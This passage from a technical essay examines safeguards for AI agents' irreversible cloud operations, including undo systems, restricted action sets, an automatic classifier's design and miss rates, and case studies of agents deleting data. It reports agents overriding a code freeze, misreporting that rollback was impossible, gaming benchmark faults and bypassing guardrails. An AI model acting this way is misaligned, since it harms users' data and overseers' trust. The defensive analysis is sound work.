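Locks can also conflict with the law. European data protection law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data in many circumstances, and the company normally has a month to respond. If the data is in a backup with a year left on its lock, the company can't erase it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes the same conflict in agents' own records. Erasing a person's data from a log that permits only additions would break that rule.

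The simplest answer is to keep the lock short. If it lasts 30 days and the backups expire soon afterwards, erased data disappears from them within weeks. Another answer is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when that customer asks for erasure. The locked copy remains, but nobody can read it. A company would need legal advice on whether this counts as erasure. Destroying keys would also become routine, so the approval rule would have to distinguish one customer's key from the key to the whole database.

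Every copy a company keeps is another copy that somebody can steal. For most companies, locking the most important backups for a few weeks is probably worth these drawbacks, but locking them for years is harder to justify unless a law requires it.

### Undo by compensation

Locks and delays preserve data, while an undo system tries to reverse whatever the agent did. One common method is the saga, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

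Suppose an agent moves the shop's orders to a larger disk:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Create a new volume | Delete the new volume |
| Copy the orders to it | Erase the copy |
| Point the shop at the new volume | Point the shop back at the old one |
| Delete the old volume | None |

If the shop doesn't work with the new volume, the software points it back at the old one, erases the copy and deletes the new volume. Deleting the old volume has no compensating action, so it belongs at the end, after the agent has tested everything else. The job then has only one step that might need a person's approval, and the company could instead delay that step for a month.

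Compensation is often imperfect. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) points out that each step of a saga takes effect immediately and is visible to other programs. If customers place orders while the shop is using the new volume, switching back to the old one would lose those orders unless somebody copied them across.

Undoing an agent's work can cause new harm. Ding and colleagues describe research on what happens when software restores an agent to an earlier checkpoint. The agent may repeat a request, such as a payment, or reuse an approval. The system that carries out the requests needs its own record of them, for the same reason a platform has to mark each of Maya's approvals as used.

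### STRATUS and its undo agent

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with built-in undo that repairs cloud services without human help. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it and a third tries to fix it. A fourth, the undo agent, reverses fixes that make things worse. It can be simple because it only has to work backwards through a list of recorded changes and restore each resource to its earlier state.

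STRATUS decides whether to keep a fix by scoring how badly the service is doing:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × failed machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the service and its score. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands while STRATUS stops its other agents from changing anything. If the final score is no higher than the first, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, and the repair agent can try something else. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 30, so the undo agent reverses the update and the score returns to 15.

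Undo made a large difference in tests of STRATUS. On 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine. It solved three when it could retry but not undo the changes from its last attempt, and two when it had only one attempt. The best competing agent on the same model solved six. The tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current systems would presumably solve more. The gap between nine and three is therefore more informative than either number, although 13 problems is a small sample.

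On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of the simulated fault disappearing when the failing component restarted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix a real fault.

The severity score is not much help with irreversible operations. Deleting a spare backup triggers no alert, breaks no service guarantee and stops no machine, so the score stays the same and STRATUS would keep the change. A separate rule protects the backup by limiting agents to actions that the system knows how to undo. STRATUS rejects other destructive actions or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when an agent asks to delete it. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not recognize every destructive action, and that perfect undo remains difficult in a real cloud, especially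 where outside systems are involved.

There is little evidence from live services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, classifies the STRATUS results as benchmark evidence. It found four other operations agents with reported use in production, but each report came from the company that built the agent, and nobody had independently replicated any of these reports.

### A short list of permitted actions

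Bindschaedler's design, which also repairs cloud services, prevents most irreversible actions by giving the agent no way to request them. The agent can only propose plans built from a set of seven actions, such as restarting a service, limiting its traffic or restoring its previous configuration, and can't run ordinary commands. A small trusted program checks each plan and carries it out.

Each action's label determines how this program recovers if the plan fails. It can repeat a restart, reverse a capacity change, and run a compensating action after diverting traffic. A company can add its own actions if it supplies the same information. The program blocks any irreversible action, such as dropping a database table, until an operator authorizes it out of band. Bindschaedler calls this "break-glass", a term usually used for emergency accounts, but it is closer to a human gate.

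In live tests on a small demonstration service, agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents (90%). Agents limited to the seven actions caused none in 30 incidents, and none in another 50 when a second agent also reviewed their plans. With samples this small, the true rates could be as high as 12% without review and 7% with it. In a larger simulation with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the limited agents caused harm in 24% of incidents without review and 4% with it.

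"Harm" here means that the service became at least 10% slower or more error-prone for over 30 seconds. As with STRATUS's score, a deleted backup wouldn't count. The irreversible actions were also outside the standard set of seven, so the experiments didn't test how well operators judge them. The design shows that an agent can do useful repair work without access to destructive commands. Recovery sometimes took about 23 seconds for services that would have restarted by themselves in ten.

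Microsoft reached a similar conclusion with Azure SRE Agent, its agent for keeping cloud services running. Jaloza (2026) writes in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review limits an agent's autonomy, while permanent credentials increase the risk. As a compromise, Microsoft moved control from the model to the software around it.

Few researchers have built undo into agents. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only 27 included any form of rollback. That count covers correcting an agent's stored memory, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest of the three. But the survey is about agents' memory and records, and companies can already use the snapshots and versioning that cloud providers have offered for years.

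### How automatic review works

An automatic reviewer examines an action before it runs and decides whether to allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail.

Some actions skip the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and search text freely, and edit files inside the project folder, where version control keeps a history. Users can also exempt narrow sets of commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest exemptions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

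Everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that checks each action in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning step by step. It works out what the command would do, including what any script the agent has just written would do. It then compares the action with a list of more than 20 kinds of forbidden behaviour, such as mass-deleting cloud storage, and checks for exceptions and whether the user asked for the action.

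The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive the commands' results either, because a web page or file could contain malicious instructions.

This makes the classifier harder to fool but gives it less information. Suppose Maya tells the agent to delete the old copy of the orders volume, and the agent asks to delete vol-4821. The classifier wasn't given the list of volumes that the agent read, so it can't determine whether vol-4821 is the old copy or the live one. Anthropic accepts this limit in exchange for better resistance to malicious instructions. A check on the cloud platform could look up when the volume last received data.

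When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A person hears about it only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is at the screen, as in a nightly job, the program stops instead. Whether a person gets involved therefore depends on how many actions the classifier has blocked, not on how much damage the next one could do. For example, the classifier would block or allow a single request to delete the last backup without consulting anyone.

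Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11% missed in the company's later, much larger experiment. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

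The second stage causes many of these misses. The quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process. Wrongly blocking one in 12 commands would make an agent that runs hundreds a day unusable. Irreversible operations are much rarer. For a team with 17 such requests a month, the first stage would wrongly block one or two. A company could reasonably treat the first stage's result as final for those operations and use both stages for everything else.

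### Why a miss costs more when the action is final

A 17% miss rate may be acceptable for actions that people can reverse. If restoring a wrongly deleted test database costs $200 of an engineer's time, each dangerous request costs an average of $34 (17% of $200). If the deletion destroys data worth $500,000, each dangerous request costs an average of $85,000 at the same miss rate.

The company also has more chances to catch a mistake that can be undone. The agent may notice that its next command fails, a monitoring system may raise an alert, or a customer may complain. If the action is irreversible, only a check beforehand can prevent the damage.

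*Parallax* combines automatic and human review in four levels. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. Pattern-matching and a small classifier handle the next group, and a separate language model judges some of the rest, up to 100 a day by default. A person reviews whatever remains uncertain. If the person doesn't answer within five minutes, or if any of the checks breaks down, the system refuses the action. It blocked 98.9% of 280 simulated attacks and no harmless actions. However, its designer chose the attacks, and an honest mistake can be harder to spot than an attack because the command doesn't look hostile.

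Sending a person only the cases that an automatic reviewer is unsure about works badly for irreversible operations, because the reviewer won't pass on a request it confidently misjudges. The fixed rules should send every irreversible operation to a person, however confident the reviewer is. Automatic review can still run first and refuse obviously bad requests, so that Maya never sees them.

An automatic check can do more than allow or refuse. Tallam lists six other responses: pausing the agent, escalating to a person, reducing the agent's permissions, changing the request, postponing it until some condition holds, and reversing an action already taken. Changing the request is especially useful for deletions. If an agent asks to delete a database without a final snapshot, the platform could add the snapshot and let the deletion go ahead without anyone having to judge whether the agent was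 right.

### Which measure to use first

A company should first try to make an operation recoverable, then try to delay it, and ask a person to approve it only when neither is good enough. Recovery comes first because it works even if everyone who should have stopped the mistake failed to and nobody notices it for a while. A delay comes second because somebody still has to notice the mistake, but they have days to do so and real evidence to look at. Approval comes last because one person has to make the right decision from a description on a phone, and the experiments with approvers give little reason to rely on that alone.

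| Operation | What an agent can do alone | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting or deleting a file | Anything, if the bucket keeps old versions | Turning versioning off or deleting old versions |
| Deleting a database | Delete it with a final snapshot that the agent can't remove | Deleting it without one |
| Removing old backups | Nothing; they expire under an agreed policy | Deleting them early, if no lock prevents it |
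| Deleting a disk or project | Start a delayed deletion that cuts off access first | Shortening the delay |
| Retiring an encryption key | Disable it | Scheduling its destruction |
| Locking data | Apply a lock up to a set maximum | Applying a longer one |
| Publishing private data or sending a large payment | Prepare it | Carrying it out |

Most of the operations in the last column remove a means of recovery, and they should be rare. For example, a company normally has little reason to shorten its backup retention, so a request to do so should look odd to the approver.

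Publishing data and sending money are the exceptions, because a snapshot can't reverse either. But a bank or payment system can often hold a payment for a day before sending it, which gives people time to object.

Some requests go to a person for approval because the company has a good reason not to wait. A customer may have a legal right to prompt erasure, or a disk full of unwanted copies may be costing thousands of dollars a month. When there is no hurry, the company can require both an approval and a delay. After Maya approves destroying a key, the 30-day wait still applies, so she can cancel if the shop's quarterly accounts fail to open in the second week.

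## Recorded incidents tested against the gate

Past incidents give a rough check on whether a company should try recovery first, then delay, and approval last. For each incident, the useful questions are whether the platform could have held the decisive operation, whether the request would have looked wrong to the approver, and whether a delay or an independent backup would have worked just as well.

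The PocketOS incident is the clearest case for a gate. According to Crane, a single call to Railway deleted the database and its backups, so Railway could have held that call for approval. An approval request naming the production volume would have looked wrong, because nobody at the company had asked for a deletion. A delay or an independent backup would also have saved the data, though the service might still have gone down for a while.

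### Replit's code freeze

Replit is a platform where people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app there when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to Tom's Hardware, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to change nothing more without explicit permission.

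Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and used Replit's database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. Replit therefore controlled every layer where a gate could go, but a gate on the control plane might have missed this deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the agent "deleted data from the production database", which suggests that it ran a command inside the database rather than deleting the database itself. To catch that, Replit would have had to inspect database commands, which is harder because ordinary apps routinely delete records.

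A gate would have enforced Lemkin's ban on changes by requiring his approval before the agent could alter live data. Because he had forbidden all changes, any such request would have looked wrong to him, whatever reason the agent gave.

The data was recovered, although the agent had told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credited Replit. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback included database changes. The agent's mistake did little lasting harm because it was too pessimistic. An agent that wrongly told an approver a deletion could be undone would be much more dangerous, which is another reason for the platform to write the approval message itself.

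Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these requires a person to approve a deletion. Separation is probably the best of them for this kind of accident, because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, even if no one is there to stop it.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem in AWS. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

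Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, the service customers use to track their AWS spending, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the incident.

Amazon disputes the cause but does not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The deletion may have required both a bad decision by the agent and an overly broad role. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The two accounts disagree more clearly about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder quotes the company as saying only that it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

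Deleting an environment is normally a control-plane operation, so AWS could have held it for approval. A gate limited to irreversible operations might not have covered it, because the service came back and neither account mentions lost data. Under the practical definition, the deletion was irreversible only if Amazon could not tolerate 13 hours without Cost Explorer, and it evidently could. The same deletion in a payment system might have qualified.

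The request might not have looked wrong either. Engineers often repair a faulty environment by rebuilding it, and engineers who trusted the agent enough to let it work unsupervised could well have approved the request. The approver would have needed to know that customers were using the environment and how long a rebuild would take.

Kiro also had its own approval step. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. A Financial Times source said the engineers let the agent work "without intervention". If both are right, the engineers had probably relaxed the default, which would have been harder if the gate had been on the platform.

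A backup would not have helped, since no data seems to have been lost. A delayed deletion that cut off access first would still have interrupted the service, but engineers might have restored access in minutes. Amazon instead made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. As Amazon describes it, the reviewer approves access rather than each action, so this is another session-bound approval.

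### The missing television season

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarised the report and put the loss at many hundreds of days of work.

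The broadcaster TV4 confirmed that a technical failure had forced it to move the premiere from 22 November to 2027. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports that TV4 found no AI involvement. The agent's role is at best unproven, since TV4's explanation is better supported than Aftonbladet's: it followed an investigation, and TV4 stands behind it publicly.

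A gate could have helped in either case, but only if it applied to people as well as agents. If TV4 is right, a company that required approval only for its agents' deletions would still have lost the season. Almost anyone on the production would have seen that a request to delete a finished season shortly before its premiere was wrong, provided the message named the season and not just a folder number. But the reports don't identify the kind of server Mastiff used, so it's unclear whether the server could have enforced such a rule.

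A working backup would have saved the edit. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that the big problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup. The loss was recoverable in a strict sense, because the raw footage survived and the editors could recut the season from scratch, but this moved the launch into another year. An occasional test restoration might have revealed the faulty backup while the edit still existed.

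### Files on one developer's computer

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported it as an allegation, and other outlets relied on TechRadar's coverage, so all of the reports rest on one person's account.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest version. The developer had asked the agent to copy files from a program that analyses stock-options data, then fix and test the copies without touching the originals. Ten of eleven tasks went well, and the last was to rebuild the test copy. It contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to files elsewhere, in this case the developer's live files. While clearing the test copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted everything it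 found.

It deleted about 55,550 files, of which the developer had wanted to delete about 7,300. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents.

No cloud provider carried out these deletions, so a cloud gate could not have held them. A prompt on the developer's own computer might not have helped either, because clearing the test copy was part of the job, and the command would have looked right to a careful reader who didn't know about the junctions. For the prompt to be useful, the software would have had to work out the effects first and warn that the command would delete 55,550 files, most of them outside the test folder.

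A backup on another machine would have limited the loss to recent work. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a backup. Moving the files to a recycle bin for a day would also have limited the loss.

Local deletions like this may not be unusual. In July 2026, as Gil notes, the investor Matt Shumer wrote on X that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. His claim also rests on one person's account, though he posted a screenshot of a message from the model acknowledging a serious loss of data.

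### UniSuper's blank parameter

The UniSuper deletion exposes a weakness in any gate that checks only for delete requests, although no agent was involved. UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. On 2 May 2024 it lost systems that it ran on Google Cloud, and it finished restoring them on 15 May, according to TechSpot. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reported that the fund's online services were inaccessible for nine days.

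UniSuper (2024) and Google said in a joint statement on 8 May that the incident was caused by a misconfiguration made while Google was setting up the service. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) later explained that Google staff had left a parameter blank in early 2023 when they used an internal tool to create one of UniSuper's private clouds, which are sets of servers reserved for one customer. The system applied a default that was unknown at the time, a fixed one-year term after which it would automatically delete the private cloud.

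The system deleted UniSuper's private cloud when its term ended. Google warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it got no warning.

A gate on delete requests would not have helped, because there was no delete request to hold. The decisive step was an instruction to create something, given a year earlier. Someone asked to approve that instruction might have missed the problem, because the form would have shown an empty field. Google writes that its staff followed internal control protocols, so the existing checks did not catch it.

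The platform could have shown the values it was about to use, including defaults. A warning such as "This private cloud will be deleted after 12 months" would have been hard to miss. The platform could also have required approval when the term ended, even though a timer triggered the deletion. Almost any approver at UniSuper would have refused then, because the servers were running the fund's services.

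As with old backups, the gate could let data expire under a policy that people had explicitly agreed to, but require approval if the expiry setting came from a default or the resource was still in use. The same rule should apply when an agent creates a database with an expiry date, since that also schedules a deletion.

UniSuper's data survived because it had backups in Google Cloud Storage, which the deletion didn't touch, and used another company's backup software. TechSpot reported that UniSuper had also lost access to its backups on Google Cloud, but Google's report contradicts this for the ones in Cloud Storage. The backups didn't prevent a long outage, and staff at UniSuper and Google worked around the clock for several days to rebuild everything. Advance notice of the deletion probably would have prevented the outage if somebody had read it.

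### Verdicts

The verdicts below assume a gate that holds irreversible requests on the cloud platform, applies to both people and agents, and shows the approver a clear description of each request.

| Incident | Could the platform have held the operation? | Would the request have looked wrong? | Would a delay or independent backup have served as well? | Would the gate have stopped it? | Basis for the facts |
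|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, if it named the production volume | Yes, for the data | Would have | Founder's account; Railway confirms the deletion |
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, but perhaps only by checking database commands | Yes, during a freeze | Yes; the data was recovered | Might have | Customer and chief executive agree on the deletion |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Yes, if the rule covered long outages | Perhaps not | A delay might have shortened the outage | Might have | Unnamed sources; Amazon disputes the cause |
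| Television edit, reported October 2026 | Unknown | Yes, if it named the season | Yes, a working backup | Might have | Unnamed sources blame an agent; TV4 blames a person |
| Local files, September 2026 | No | Probably not | Yes | Would not | One developer's account |
| UniSuper, May 2024 | Not by watching delete requests | Yes, if asked when the term ended | Backups saved the data but not the service | Would not | Google's own report |

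These judgements are about events that never happened, so even the confident ones could be wrong. "Would have" for PocketOS assumes that somebody read the message and refused, though an unanswered request would also have left the data intact. The chance of a refusal would have been about one in seven if the approver had been as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and about three in four if the approver had been as attentive and well informed as the best-informed volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study.

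The requests look more suspicious in hindsight than they would have at the time. In the PocketOS incident, an approver would not have known the outcome and would have seen one more request from an agent that was usually right. A refusal might not have stopped the agent either, since an agent blocked on one route may look for another.

The evidence for backups is firmer. Five of the six incidents destroyed data, and in three of them, PocketOS, Replit and UniSuper, people recovered it from a rollback or a backup. In the other two, the television edit and the local files, a recent independent copy would have restored most of it without anyone having to spot a bad request. But the six cases were chosen because they differ, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is.

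### Cyera's 188 cases

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for Cyera, a data security company. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

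| Category | Cases | Would a gate on irreversible cloud operations help? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 | For cloud resources, but not local files or Git history |
| Weak access control, bypassed guardrails or extra privileges | 59 | Only if the agent then attempted a gated operation |
| Service and physical disruption | 30 | Only where the agent destroyed cloud resources |
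| Silent corruption or false records | 23 | Rarely |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 | Only where the agent published data through the platform |
| Financial harm | 19 | Rarely |

The category counts add up to 218, not 188, so some cases may appear in more than one category, or the counts may include cases with an attacker. The categories also mix causes with effects, because weak access control can lead to a deletion. Still, deletions make up only about 30% of the entries, and a cloud gate could have covered only some of those.

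The financial cases show why limits other than approval are needed. One agent made 2.3 million calls to an outside service over a weekend, which cost $47,000. No single call was worth a person's attention, so a spending cap would have been a better safeguard than approval. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate incidents with a bill of exactly $47,000, so some may be retellings of the same event.

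Other entries need caution too. Their account of PocketOS describes some data as permanently lost, although Railway had restored it a month before they published. They present the Kiro outage without Amazon's denial. They also drew on OECD trackers. One AI-generated OECD entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), records "permanent data loss" although the data was later recovered.

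Cyera sells products for protecting company data, so it benefits if agents look dangerous. The cases may still be real, and Halamish and Tokarev are probably right that companies keep many incidents quiet. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to wider use of coding agents. Growing press interest could explain part of it.

A collection like this also leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong and the near misses that somebody caught in time. It includes 65 deletions but doesn't give the total number of agent runs, so it can't show what share of requests are harmful. A company needs that share to decide whether approvals are worth requiring. It could get a better estimate for its own systems by logging every request its approvers refuse and checking afterwards which ones were dangerous.
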